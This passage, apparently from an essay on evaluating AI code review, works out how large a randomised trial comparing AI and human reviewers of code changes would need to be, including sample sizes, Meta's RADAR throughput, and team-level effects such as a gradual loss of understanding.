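The company would have to count every change in the human group, even those a reviewer approved without reading. If it left out careless approvals, it would be comparing the AI model with an ideal reviewer instead of the people it employs. A third group with both kinds of review would show whether people add anything after the AI model's review.

Incidents are rare, so the trial would have to be large. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident after human review, the formula used for canary releases gives a sample of about 78,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 in 1,000. The total of about 156,000 is most of what He and colleagues' company produced in 28 months. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, and at that rate Meta could collect enough in about a week.

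Experimenting on only the safest changes would reveal the least, because they rarely cause incidents. If one low-risk change in 50,000 caused an incident, detecting the same proportional rise would take about 3.9 million changes in each group, or most of a year at Meta's highest rate. A smaller trial could easily miss a real difference. Several companies could combine their results, or a single company could include riskier changes and keep a quick way to undo them.

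Randomly assigning individual changes to AI or human review would miss some effects of removing human reviewers. If AI models reviewed half of the changes, human reviewers would have more time for the rest and might catch more faults than they normally do. Programmers would also keep learning from the remaining human reviews. To measure a gradual loss of understanding, companies would have to assign whole teams to AI or human review for a year or more, then compare how quickly each team repaired failures and how hard its code had become to change.
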